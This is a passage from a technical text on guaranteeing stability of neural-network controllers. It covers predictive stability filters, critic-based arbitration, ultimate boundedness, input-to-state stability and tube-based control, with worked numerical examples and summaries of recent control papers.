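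J_B(k+1) = V(k) − ζℓ(x(k), u(k)),

where ζ lies between a positive minimum ζ_min and 1.

The problem remains solvable under the lower cap. The shifted plan omits the stage cost of the step just taken, and the designer chooses V_f so that the appended step adds no net cost. Its total cost is therefore at most V(k) − ℓ, which is within the new cap. For the first step, Milios and colleagues set the cap to γ times the lowest possible cost, with γ at least 1. Since V(k) falls by at least ζ_min ℓ at each step and cannot become negative, ℓ tends to zero and the state tends to the target.

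For the example plant, let ℓ = x², V_f = (4/3)x² and N = 1. The baseline halves the state, so V_f falls by exactly x² per step, as required. Suppose the state starts at 1, the first cap is 4/3 (the cost of the baseline's plan), and the network always pushes outwards as hard as the filter allows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with ζ = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
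| State with ζ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Cap with ζ = 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

With ζ = 1, the worst network does as well as the baseline. With ζ = 0.1, the state can move away from the target again, but the cap still falls. In the long run the state shrinks by about 2% per step.

### Bounded convergence and uniform asymptotic stability

With this cap, the filter has what Milios and colleagues call *bounded convergence*. For any chosen tolerance, a system that starts close enough to the target at time 0 stays within that tolerance and converges to the target. *Uniform asymptotic stability* also requires the same starting distance to work from every later time, so a system that reaches the target has to stay there.

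Suppose the example plant starts at 0.8 with ζ = 0.1, and the network sends −0.96, which takes the state exactly to 0. The plan's cost is 0.64 and the next cap is 0.576. The network can now push the state out to 0.66, because most of the permitted cost is unused. The stage costs over the whole run add up to at most V(0)/ζ_min, which is 6.4 here, so the state can be more than 0.5 from the target for at most 25 steps, though these steps may come late in the run.

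Milios and colleagues suggest bounded convergence for collecting data, where the system should explore and then return for another run. To obtain uniform asymptotic stability, they make the cap depend on the current state by setting it to the cost of a stored plan. Inside the terminal set, this cost may not exceed V_f(x), so the cap is zero at the target and the state cannot leave it.

The test of the bounded-convergence version used a simulated car that makes two lane changes under a simulated human driver. The linear model has six states and is based on a speed of 10 metres per second. The car starts half a metre to the side. The filter runs every 0.02 seconds and looks 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead. It chooses ζ at each step, with ζ_min set to 0.1.

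During the first five seconds, ζ averaged 0.18 and the filter could pass the driver's steering directly, even a very harsh command at 4.6 seconds. After that, the driver's commands would have made the car unstable, so the filter intervened. It held ζ at its minimum of 0.1, which left the driver as much influence as the convergence condition allowed. The simulation uses the same model as the filter, so it does not test what happens when the model is wrong.

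### Disturbances and a stored plan

Didier, Zanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances*, include disturbances of known maximum size. Their filter also keeps a stored plan, and its Lyapunov function V(x, plan) is the cost of following that plan from x. A new plan is acceptable only if

V(predicted next state, next stored plan) ≤ V(x, stored plan) − (1 − ρ)ℓ,

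where ℓ is the stage cost of the stored plan's first step. With ρ = 0, the new plan has to be at least as good as the stored one. Values closer to 1 allow a slower decrease, and a very large ρ turns the filter back into an ordinary safety filter.

The state alone cannot carry the proof, because the same x with two different stored plans can lead to two different commands. Didier and colleagues therefore treat the state and the plan together as an extended state s, and prove that

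‖s(k)‖ ≤ β(‖s(0)‖, k) + γ(‖w‖).

The first term fades with time and the second grows with the largest disturbance. They call this *robust asymptotic stability*. Despite the name, a system with a persistent disturbance reaches only a region around the target. If the disturbance is zero, the state and the stored plan converge to zero.

To keep the problem solvable under disturbances, the filter plans within tighter limits and corrects the stored plan after each disturbance. In the example plant, the baseline halves any deviation from the plan at each step, so disturbances of up to 0.05 per step can move the state away from the plan by at most 0.05 after one step, 0.075 after two and never more than 0.1. A safety limit of 2 therefore becomes 1.95 for the first planned state, 1.925 for the second and at least 1.9 for all later ones. The limits on the planned commands are tightened similarly,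 by up to 0.07.

Didier and colleagues simulated a miniature car that has slid on a slippery surface and has to return to the middle of a straight road, with a permitted offset of 0.1. The filter works in steps of 10 milliseconds and uses a linear model at 1.1 metres per second. A deliberately poor steering law stands in for a human driver or a badly trained network. They compared ρ = 0, 0.99 and 1000:

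- All three settings kept the car within its limits.
- ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.99 also stabilised it, and 0.99 needed fewer interventions but converged more slowly.
- ρ = 1000 enforced safety only.

The filter performed similarly on a nonlinear car model without added disturbances. The disturbance set covers the difference between the two models only approximately and within a limited range of states, so this result is evidence of robustness, but the proof doesn't cover it. With random disturbances in the linear model, the stability constraint kept making the filter intervene even close to the target.

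### A second optimisation as a reference

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MPC as a Copilot*, solve two problems at each step in what they call the Predictive Safety–Stability Filter. The first is ordinary MPC, which finds the cheapest plan of N steps. Its cost V*(x) depends only on the present state and serves as the Lyapunov function. The second problem looks for the command closest to the network's, using a plan of M ≤ N steps that meets two conditions:

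- it ends at the state that the cheapest plan reaches after M steps,
- it costs at most aℓ(x, u₀) more than the first M steps of the cheapest plan.

After the M steps, the system can follow the rest of the cheapest plan, so the total cost is at most V*(x) + aℓ. Taking the first command removes one stage cost ℓ, which gives

V*(x⁺) ≤ V*(x) − (1 − a)ℓ(x, u₀).

For any a below 1, V* falls at every step and the loop is asymptotically stable. With a = 0, the filter normally returns the MPC command whatever the network proposes. A one-step plan has the same effect if different commands always lead to different states, because it has to end where the optimal plan ends. A larger a or M lets the filter accept a wider range of network commands. If a is 1 or more, the filter guarantees only safety.

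Yan et al. warn that the stability constraints of the two earlier filters may make the problem unsolvable. But Milios et al. and Didier et al. both prove recursive feasibility under their stated assumptions, so the warning applies only if those assumptions fail. The 2026 filter does not yet handle disturbances, and it requires the permitted states to form a convex set, which rules out an obstacle in the middle of a room.

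In a first simulation, a plant with two states starts at (2, −2), a corner of its permitted square. The external command exceeds the actuator limit in one component and makes the second state grow by 10% per step. With N = 5, M = 2 and a = 0.95, the filter brings the state to the origin. As the state approaches the origin, the set of permitted commands shrinks to a single point, so the network has no influence there. If the MPC plan is limited to one step, no plan exists from the same starting state and the filter cannot start.

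A second simulation sends a wheeled robot to the corner of its permitted area and back. The external controller always steers towards the corner. The filter starts with a = 100 and switches to a = 0.5 after 20, 30 or 40 steps of 0.2 seconds. In all three cases, the robot returned to its starting point and kept its heading within 60 degrees. Two separate controllers without a filter moved it faster but violated the heading limit. The simulated robot's terminal set contains only the origin, and for that case Yan and colleagues claim convergence but not Lyapunov stability, which is a weaker result than their main theorem.

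### Arbitration by a critic

The methods above need a plant model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding good outcomes, often works without one. It usually trains a second network alongside the controller, a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow from a state and command. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, use the critic to choose between the network and a baseline. At step t of a run, the network's command u passes if

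Q(x, u) ≥ Q† + ν,

where Q is the critic's estimate, Q† is the best value accepted so far in the run and ν is a fixed positive margin. If the test fails, the command still passes with probability pλᵗ, which fades during the run if λ is below 1.

The convergence argument bounds the number of times the supervisor can accept the neural controller's action. If the critic's values lie between −100 and 0 and ν is 0.5, the first test can succeed at most 201 times. The expected number of random acceptances is at most p/(1 − λ), which is 100 for p = 1 and λ = 0.99. After a finite time, only the baseline acts, and it takes the system to the goal. This argument holds even if the critic's values are completely wrong.

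Switching between stabilising policies can fail to stabilise the system, as *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) also notes, but here the switching must eventually stop. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) uses the same argument for a wrapper around a trained policy. The long-run guarantee then comes entirely from the baseline, which has sole control after the network's last turn.

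The baseline must be able to reach the goal from wherever the network leaves the system. In the example plant, just four full pushes from the target make recovery impossible. A critic rule therefore also needs a containment rule. Bolychev and colleagues bound the excursion and the time to reach the goal for a modified version of their method, but they assume the baseline can reach the goal from every state.

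They use the method only in training. The probability of choosing the network rises during training until the baseline is no longer used, and the final network runs alone. They state that the method imposes no safety constraints and that their basic theorem, which assumes runs of unlimited length, explains good training results and is not a guarantee. The theorem should not count as evidence that the deployed network is stable.

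### Checking and repairing a learned certificate

A monitor can use a learned Lyapunov function even if nobody has verified it offline. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues train a pair of neural Lyapunov functions together with the controller. At run time, a monitor uses them to choose waypoints from a planner's path so that the controller follows a collision-free route. The monitor is no more reliable than the learned functions, which may be wrong at states missing from the training data.

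Other designs update the Lyapunov function during operation. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024) uses the critic as a Lyapunov function and changes the critic's weights only if the new ones satisfy Lyapunov-like constraints. If no such weights exist, a baseline controller takes over until the robot is closer to the goal and an update is possible again. The goal-reaching guarantee holds for any positive required improvement, provided that the baseline reaches the goal. The paper includes experiments on a mobile robot.

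If a repair changes the function V, V can appear to fall while the state grows, and the supervisor must prevent this. Suppose V = x² and the state is 1, so V is 1. The state then moves to 1.3 and the update changes the function to V = 0.5x². V is now 0.845, which looks like a decrease even though the state is farther from the target. Fixed bounds on the function limit this growth. If every version must satisfy V ≥ 0.5x² and V may never rise above 1, the state stays within 1.41 of the target.

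According to *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2022), the bound on the time to reach the target is much more conservative when the supervisor doesn't use a known Lyapunov function for the baseline.

### What the guarantee costs

Enforcing the decrease at run time has a large advantage over offline proofs for neural controllers, because the stability guarantee holds for any network, as the containment guarantee does, and the proof does not become harder as the network grows. A predictive filter with a stability constraint also rules out the undesired equilibria of barrier-function filters, because the required decrease prevents the state from stopping away from the target.

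**Model accuracy** matters more with the supervisor than with the baseline alone. In the example plant, the baseline stabilises the target for any true growth factor up to 1.7. The supervisor from the start of this chapter assumes a factor of 1.2 and accepts any command predicted to lower V by at least 10%. In the worst case, the network always sends −0.251x, which only just passes. If the true factor is 1.3, the state grows by about 5% per step while the supervisor predicts a decrease every time. The supervised loop is guaranteed to converge only for factors between about 1.15 and 1.25. Requiring the predicted state to shrink by at least half at every step restores the upper limit of 1.7, but then the network can never be slower than the baseline.

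**Computing time** is also limited. The car filters have 20 and 10 milliseconds per step, and Yan and colleagues solve two optimization problems in each step. None of the three papers reports how long its solver took. Recursive feasibility means that a solution exists, but the solver may not find it in time. Didier and colleagues need only a feasible plan, not an optimal one. Their stored plan is already feasible, so the filter can apply that plan's first command if the solver fails. The proof by Yan and colleagues uses the exact optimum of the first problem, so it does not cover a solver that stops early.

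If a disturbance larger than assumed pushes the system to a state from which no plan exists, even a perfect solver cannot find one. The engineer has to specify separately what the supervisor does in that case.

**Performance** suffers when a good manoeuvre raises the Lyapunov function for longer than the filter allows. An aircraft may have to climb away from its planned path to avoid traffic, and the wheeled robot could reach its corner only because setting a = 100 had switched off the stability condition. If the controller tracks a moving reference, as in the lane-change test, planned manoeuvres no longer count as errors, but unplanned ones still do. The designer can loosen ζ, ρ or a, but this also lets a bad network keep the system away from its target for longer. None of the three filter papers tested a trained neural network, so they do not show how often the constraint would reduce a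 competent network's performance.

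## What does ultimate boundedness promise, and when is it too weak?

A persistent disturbance or small errors in a trained network can keep a system from settling exactly at its target. *Ultimate boundedness* guarantees that the state still enters a ball of known size around the target within a known time and stays there.

### The definition and the theorem

Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, a set of lecture notes that follows Hassan Khalil's standard textbook, calls a system *uniformly ultimately bounded* with bound b if

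for every a < c there is a T such that ‖x(t₀)‖ ≤ a implies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ b for all t ≥ t₀ + T.

The constant c limits how far from the target the system may start. "Uniformly" means that T does not depend on the starting time t₀. This definition puts no limit on the state until T has passed.

The standard theorem uses a Lyapunov-like function V that has to fall only outside a ball of radius μ:

- α₁(‖x‖) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖), where α₁ and α₂ are continuous, increasing and zero at zero,
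- dV/dt ≤ −W(x) whenever ‖x‖ ≥ μ, where W is positive away from the target.

The ultimate bound is then b = α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ)), if the system starts in a level set of V inside the region where both conditions hold. V decreases everywhere outside the ball, so the state enters the smallest level set that contains the ball and then stays in that set.

The bound is usually larger than μ because level sets are rarely round. For V = x₁² + 9x₂² and μ = 0.1, the smallest level set that contains the ball is V ≤ 0.09. It extends to 0.3 along the x₁ axis, so b = 0.3. In discrete time, the proof must also show that the state cannot jump from inside the ball to outside the level set in one step.

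Schuster's example is dx/dt = −x + δ sin t. With V = x²/2,

dV/dt ≤ −x² + δ|x|,

which is negative whenever |x| > δ. A start at distance a > δ comes within any b > δ after at most ln((a − δ)/(b − δ)) seconds. For δ = 0.1 and a = 1, that is 2.2 seconds for b = 0.2 and 4.5 seconds for b = 0.11. The actual motion settles into a swing of about 0.07. The bound is about 40% larger because the proof treats the push as if it always acted outwards at full strength.

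The survey *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) covers schemes in which a network learns from the output of a conventional feedback controller. Most of these schemes guarantee only ultimate boundedness, which their proofs derive from dV/dt ≤ −kV + C. This inequality gives an upper bound on V that converges to C/k at the rate e^(−kt). Fewer works prove asymptotic stability.

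### An imperfect copy of the baseline

Suppose a network imitates the baseline of the example plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with an error e of at most 0.2. Its command is u = −0.7x + e, so

x⁺ = 0.5x + e + w and |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.25.

While the actuator is within its limit, the distance to the target must shrink whenever it exceeds the ultimate bound, (0.2 + 0.05)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. From a distance of 1, the state is within 0.75 of the target after one step, 0.625 after two and 0.563 after three, so it comes within 0.6 in at most three steps. Farther out, the actuator limit slows the approach. From 4, the state can take 12 steps to come within 0.6, and from 4.75 or beyond it may never return.

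No smaller bound holds for every network with this error, because a constant error of 0.2 and a constant push of 0.05 hold the state at 0.5. The engineer can also work backwards from a required long-run distance r from the target, which limits the network's error to 0.5r − 0.05. For r = 0.3 the limit is 0.1, and for r = 0.1 it is zero because the disturbance alone can hold the state 0.1 from the target.

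*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies the same idea to predictive controllers. The designer first chooses the largest acceptable network error and multiplies it by the plant's sensitivity to its command to get an equivalent disturbance. The designer then makes the predictive controller robust to that disturbance before replacing it with a network.

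### Input-to-state and practical stability

An ultimate bound applies to one maximum disturbance. *Input-to-state stability* covers disturbances of every size with a fading term and a disturbance term, like the bound that Didier and colleagues prove for their predictive filter:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(t₀)‖, t − t₀) + γ(largest disturbance).

where γ(0) = 0. For the baseline near the target, where the actuator limit plays no part, the formula is

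|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 2 max|w|.

If the largest disturbance halves, so does the ball, and without any disturbance the state converges to the target.

A system can be stable without disturbances and still lack this property. Schuster gives the example dx/dt = −3x + (1 + 2x²)u, which converges to zero from every initial state when u = 0. With a constant input of 1 and an initial state of 2, the state becomes infinite after 0.41 seconds. Under the same input, the state remains bounded if it starts below 1, so a few tests near the target could miss the problem.

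*Input-to-state practical stability* adds a constant to the right-hand side. For the imperfect copy of the baseline,

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 2 max|w| + 0.4.

The 0.4 comes from the network's error and remains even when there is no disturbance.

The terminology varies. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) calls a loop "practically stable" if its tracking error is ultimately bounded. Its networks learn the terms needed to cancel the plant's nonlinearity, and the remaining tracking error would vanish if those terms were exact. The proof relies on the theorem that a suitable network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region with small error. The theorem does not give the approximation error of a particular trained network, so an engineer still has to determine that error to know the size of the ball.

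### A network that is unstable at its target

Consider the network u = −0.7x + 0.2 sin(20x). Its error is never more than 0.2, and it is zero at the target, so the undisturbed loop has an equilibrium there. Close to 0, sin(20x) is about 20x, which gives

x⁺ ≈ 0.5x + 4x = 4.5x.

The equilibrium is therefore unstable, so no Lyapunov function can prove strict stability for this loop. From 0.01, the state moves to 0.045, 0.178, 0.007, 0.030, 0.126 and 0.179. But the bound of 0.5 still holds, because it depends only on the size of the error.

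The actual motion stays well inside the bound. Without disturbance, a state that starts near 0 never gets farther than 0.241 from it. Every resting point in that range is unstable, so the state almost never settles. The loop also has a stable resting point at 0.398, and a state that starts at 0.39 converges to that point instead of the target.

The slope of the error matters as well as its size. An error of 0.2 sin(2x) also has a maximum of 0.2, but the slope of the loop at the target is 0.9 and the undisturbed state converges to 0. Measuring only the largest error therefore cannot distinguish these two networks.

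*Neural-ESO* (2026) combines a network with an observer, which uses measurements to estimate what the network does not capture. It limits the network's slope through its Lipschitz constant, and a smaller constant lowers the gains that the controller and observer need. The guarantee is still ultimate boundedness, because V is certain to fall only while the combined error is above a fixed threshold.

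### Replacing the network near the target

If a linear controller takes over close to the target, an ultimate bound can become asymptotic stability. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, prove this for a network that imitates a nonlinear predictive controller (NMPC). The network outputs a plan of several commands, each within a chosen distance of the optimal one. The cost J of the plan then satisfies

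J(next step) − J(now) ≤ −λ_min(Q)‖x‖² + D,

where Q contains the weights on the state in the cost, λ_min(Q) is its smallest eigenvalue, and D is the most that the network's errors can add. J falls while the state is far enough away for the first term to outweigh D, so the state is ultimately bounded.

In their second theorem, a linear controller takes over inside an ellipse xᵀPx ≤ α around the target. The loop is asymptotically stable if

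D < α λ_min(Q)/λ_max(P).

Under this condition, J falls everywhere outside the ellipse, so the state must enter it. The example plant needs a similar condition. A constant network error of 0.2 holds the undisturbed state at 0.4, so a baseline that takes over only within 0.3 of the target might never act. If the baseline takes over within 0.6, the state always reaches that range and then converges to 0.

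Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated plant with two states, each limited to 2 in size. The edge of the ellipse is between 0.39 and 0.85 from the target. For an ellipse of this size, D must stay below 0.078, so they limited the error in each command to 0.00026, or 0.013% of the largest permitted command. They trained a network with eight hidden layers on 6 million examples.

About 91% of 100,000 sampled runs kept the error within this limit throughout. From this, Yu and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the proof covers at least 90.5% of the possible starts. In a separate test, all 500,000 runs converged without breaking a constraint, so Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are much stricter than this plant needs. They also warn that the handover may cause a jolt.

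The asymptotic stability comes from the linear controller, which acts alone near the target. The theorem also assumes an exact model and perfect measurements. With a persistent disturbance, the state can again only reach a ball around the target.

### A controller that cannot measure the whole state

Many controllers receive only some of the state variables. In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) simulate a chemical reactor whose controller measures a concentration but not the temperature. The original controller combines a predictive controller with a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing state. A network with internal memory replaces both and cuts the average computing time from 193 milliseconds to 0.06 milliseconds.

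Xie and colleagues train this network together with a function V of the reactor's state and the network's memory. V does not have to fall at every step. The condition covers two steps:

τV(k+2) + V(k+1) − (1 + τ)V(k) ≤ −S(k),

where S is positive away from the target. With τ = 0, this is the ordinary decrease condition. Training produced τ = 0.81. If V is 1 now and S is negligible, V may rise to 1.2 at the next step if it drops to 0.75 or less at the one after. The state still converges without noise, because the combination (1 + τ)V(k) + τV(k+1) falls at every step.

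For bounded measurement noise, Xie and colleagues relax the condition by a constant plus a term that depends on the noise, and prove that the loop then has input-to-state practical stability. They found no violation of the relaxed condition in 150,000 simulated runs, and conclude with 99.9999% confidence that at most one new run in 10,000 would violate it.

This is statistical evidence about runs of 80 steps, whereas the theorem requires the condition to hold for every possible motion at all future times. The theorem also assumes that the network holds the reactor exactly at its target when there is no noise. Training penalises deviations but does not rule them out.

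In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues weakened the original controller by letting it plan only one step ahead. From 2,000 starts, the weakened controller and a network trained only to imitate it each reached the target 1,208 times. A network also trained with the stability terms reached it 1,309 times. The improvement is modest, and the 691 failures show that adding a Lyapunov condition to the training goal does not guarantee stability.

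### Random disturbances

A random disturbance may occasionally push the state out of a set to which it usually returns. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, therefore require V to fall only on average. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of V, Δ the longest distance the state can move in one step, and M, ε and δ positive numbers. Their conditions are:

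- V is never negative.
- Wherever V ≥ M, its expected value at the next step is lower by at least ε.
- Outside the target set, V ≥ M + LΔ + δ.

They call such a V a *stabilizing ranking supermartingale*, after the mathematical term for a random process that never rises on average. Their main theorem states that the state eventually stays in the target set with probability 1, even if it can leave at first. The proof has two steps. The state first reaches the inner set, where V ≤ M, with probability 1. From there, they argue, it leaves the target set with probability at most

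p = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ).

The probability of leaving N times would then be at most pᴺ, which tends to zero.

The second step contains an error because p limits only the chance that the state leaves the target set *before it next returns to the inner set*. V may rise on average inside the inner set, so the state can leave the inner set repeatedly, each time with a new chance of leaving the target set.

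A simple system shows that the theorem is false as stated. Its state is a whole number that always moves from 0 to 1. From any other number, it moves down by 1 with probability 0.6 and up by 1 with probability 0.4. The function V(x) = x meets all three conditions for the target set {0, 1, 2}, with M = 1, ε = 0.2 and δ = 1. But the state leaves this set infinitely often and spends about 37% of its time outside.

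The conditions prove that the state keeps returning to the inner set, in at most V/ε steps on average. The stronger conclusion would follow if V also never rose on average inside the inner set. Ansaripour and colleagues discuss an older certificate with such a condition, but their verifier cannot check it because the verifier tests for a strict decrease, which is impossible where V is at its minimum.

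Training and checking controllers for two plants with two states each took 44 and 61 minutes. For one of the plants, a pendulum, the target set contains 98% of the permitted states, all but two strips at the edges. Staying in that set would be little evidence that the pendulum is balanced, although the learned function also identifies a smaller region inside it.

### Why accept a ball?

When a disturbance persists, convergence to a ball is often the best any controller can achieve. In the example plant, the disturbance acts after the controller chooses its command, so no controller can guarantee a distance below 0.05. The baseline guarantees 0.1, and its imperfect copy guarantees 0.5. An engineer can compare these distances with what the task requires.

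Unlike a Lyapunov proof for one network, the bound also survives retraining, as long as the new network's error is still at most 0.2.

An ultimate bound is also useful with a supervisor. The containment supervisor described earlier takes over when the state of the example plant passes 3. If the state starts at 1 and the network's error is at most 0.2, the state stays well below 3, so the supervisor never acts and switching cannot destabilise the loop. If the error is larger than assumed, the supervisor still keeps the state within 4.65.

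Engineers sometimes give up asymptotic stability on purpose. A controller whose command jumps between two values can hold a target exactly, but GlobalSpec's *Systems and Control* warns that rapid switching can excite vibrations in the plant. The remedy is a *boundary layer*, a narrow band around the target in which the command changes continuously. The loop may then be only ultimately bounded. Suppose dx/dt = u + 0.2, the target is x = 0, and the command jumps between −1 and 1 as x changes sign. If the jump is replaced by u = −10x within 0.1 of the target, the state settles at x = 0.02. Many machines can tolerate such an offset in return for smooth operation.

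### When the bound is too weak

**The ball may not fit inside the safe set.** If the example plant must stay within 0.4 of its target, an ultimate bound of 0.5 does not show that it is safe. Even a bound of 0.3 is not enough, because the state could exceed 0.4 before it reaches the ball. A safety claim therefore also needs an invariant set within the limits.

**The state can move freely inside the ball.** With the sine-error network, the state moves from 0.045 to 0.178 and then to 0.007. The network's commands at the first two states are 0.12 and −0.21, while the baseline would send −0.03 and −0.12. The bound allows such reversals, as do the verified proofs that exclude a neighbourhood of the target. An engineer who needs smooth motion has to limit the change in the command separately.

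**A finite bound can be too large to use.** Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, study a supervisor that tries out N controllers on an unknown linear plant, although some of them make it unstable. With probability 1 − δ, it finds the right controller in a number of steps that grows as N log²N. They also bound the sum of ‖x‖² over the whole run by

C₀ × (disturbance energy during the search) + C₁ × (disturbance energy afterwards),

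where the energy includes the test signals that the supervisor adds to the commands. This limits the total size of the state over time instead of giving a ball that it must enter, but the problem with large constants is the same. C₀ grows as exp(O(N log(N/δ))). For 21 controllers and δ = 0.01, the exponent is about 161 if the constant hidden in the O-notation is 1, and C₀ is then about 10⁷⁰. No physical machine could survive a transient anywhere near that size.

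Sun and Jadbabaie explain that a supervisor that has to test destabilising controllers cannot avoid some exponential penalty. Their bound assumes that all the destabilising controllers run one after another, which their selection rule makes very unlikely. In a simulation with 21 candidates, the supervisor produced a smaller transient than a classical design, mainly because it dropped a controller as soon as it detected instability. The simulation is evidence that the method can work well, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how far the state may go during the search.

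## What does a tube around the planned motion guarantee?

A *tube* consists of a set of states around each point of a planned motion. If a machine's state starts inside the tube, it stays inside for as long as the guarantee lasts. A machine that follows a path needs a limit like this, which moves with the path and holds from the start, whereas an ultimate bound limits the distance from a fixed target, and only after a certain time.

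### A tube for the example plant

Let z be the planned state and v the planned command, so that z⁺ = 1.2z + v. A network follows the plan by sending v plus a correction, with an error e of at most 0.2:

u = v − 0.7(x − z) + e.

The deviation from the plan, d = x − z, then follows

d⁺ = 0.5d + e + w.

The network's error and the disturbance add up to at most 0.25 per step. If |d| ≤ 0.5, the next deviation is at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a tube with a half-width of 0.5 is invariant. The ultimate bound in the previous chapter was also 0.5, but here the state is within 0.5 of the plan at every step, whatever the planned motion is.

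The plan has to leave room for the deviation. If the state must stay within 2, the plan must stay within 1.5. The correction can reach 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the network's error can reach 0.2, so the plan must leave 0.55 of the command range free and can use only 0.45. This slows the plan, which takes seven steps to bring z from 1.5 to 0 instead of the two it would need with the full command.

### Tube predictive control

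David Mayne, María Seron and Saša Raković published the standard form of *tube predictive control* in 2005, for linear plants with bounded disturbances. The designer first chooses a correction law and computes an invariant set for the deviation, like the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 above. At each step, the controller finds the plan that minimizes the objective while staying within the tightened limits and starting close enough to the real state for that state to be in the tube. It sends the first planned command plus the correction. The real state then stays within the original limits at all times and converges to the tube around the target.

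Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, used this method on a small robot that balances on two wheels. Their predictive controller was too slow for the robot's processor, so they trained a network with 36 hidden neurons on about 2.3 million solved examples to imitate it. They designed the tube for a command error of up to 0.075 volts, or 3.75% of the 2-volt limit, and chose the correction law that tightened the limits least. The tube is an ellipsoid of radius 0.696, in weighted units that combine position, speed, pitch and pitch rate.

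In five runs where the robot had to stand still, it stayed within all six limits on its motion. In five runs with a moving reference, it exceeded four of them, and the pitch error reached 0.326 radians against a limit of 0.218. Poor imitation alone is unlikely to explain this, because the network's error generally stayed below 0.075 volts in the runs Detailleur and colleagues examined. They attribute part of it to play in the gears. The design allows for 0.075 volts of error in total, and the network's own error can take up all of that allowance, leaving none for the gears.

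They also prove asymptotic stability for the linearised model with this network. That proof depends on the same model, so it does not show that the real robot stays within its limits either.

### Contraction metrics

In a nonlinear plant, the way a deviation develops depends on where the plan is, so a single invariant set may not fit every part of the path. *Contraction* deals with this by comparing neighbouring motions. A *contraction metric* M(x) is a positive definite matrix that varies with the state and gives a small displacement s the length √(sᵀMs). If J is the matrix of slopes (the Jacobian) of the closed loop, every such length shrinks at a rate of at least c wherever

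MJ + JᵀM + dM/dt + 2cM ≤ 0,

meaning that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. Adding up the lengths along a path between two states gives a distance D between them, and

D(x(t), z(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) D(x(0), z(0)).

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller π and a metric together and verify the condition over whole boxes of states. Their network follows a plan by sending

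u = π(x) − π(z) + v.

With π(x) = −0.7x, this is the correction law used above for the example plant.

The test case is a simulated quadrotor with ten states. Training took under 11 minutes and produced a verified region that extends 10 metres from the centre in each direction, with roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. The contraction rate is 0.1 per second. The quadrotor followed several curved paths from random starting states in this region. In some runs it left the region, but the controller brought it back.

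The proof covers far fewer starting states than the simulations because it requires the whole tube to fit inside the verified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues show that if a ball of radius r around the plan always fits, starting within r√(a/b) of the plan is sufficient, where a and b are the smallest and largest values that M can take. Here a = 1 and b = 50. For a quadrotor that hovers in the middle of the region, the limit on roll and pitch keeps r below 0.39, so the rule covers starts within 0.056 of the plan, or 5.6 centimetres if the whole deviation is in position. A more exact calculation of the tube might allow a larger deviation.

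The theorem also assumes an exact model, no disturbance and unlimited commands. If a disturbance can increase the distance by at most p per second, the distance shrinks only while it exceeds p/c, where c is the contraction rate. The tube then has a fixed half-width of p/c, so slower contraction makes it wider. With c = 0.1, the half-width is ten times p. The paper leaves command limits and a proof that the state stays in the verified region for future work.

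### Reachable tubes for the actual network

*Reachability analysis* computes a tube from the network's weights instead of from a bound on its error. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues start with a box of possible states and use α,β-CROWN to compute a second box that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives a forward tube that is valid for as many time steps as the engineer computes.

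Each box is slightly too large, and the next step starts from that oversized box. One cause is the *dependency problem*. Suppose the example plant runs under the baseline without disturbance, starting within 0.1 of the target. A simple method that bounds 1.2x and −0.7x separately loses the fact that both use the same x, so it multiplies the width by 1.9 at each step instead of 0.5. After five steps it gives a half-width of 2.5, although the true value is 0.003. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN preserve this dependence and largely avoid the problem.

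The *wrapping effect* comes from the shape of the sets. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If this happens at every step, the computed box is four times as wide after four steps, even though the true set has not grown.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how much such errors matter. They compute a *backward* tube, which contains every state from which the system could fail within a given time. The system must therefore stay outside this tube. Their method lays a grid over the states and computes how close to failure the worst case can come from each grid point. They compared it with NNV, a widely used tool that propagates sets, on a simulated rover with a neural controller and one obstacle. The rover drives at 1 metre per second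 and may misjudge its position by 0.5 metres along each axis. The table gives the volumes of the two tubes in square metres times radians:

| Horizon | Grid method | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

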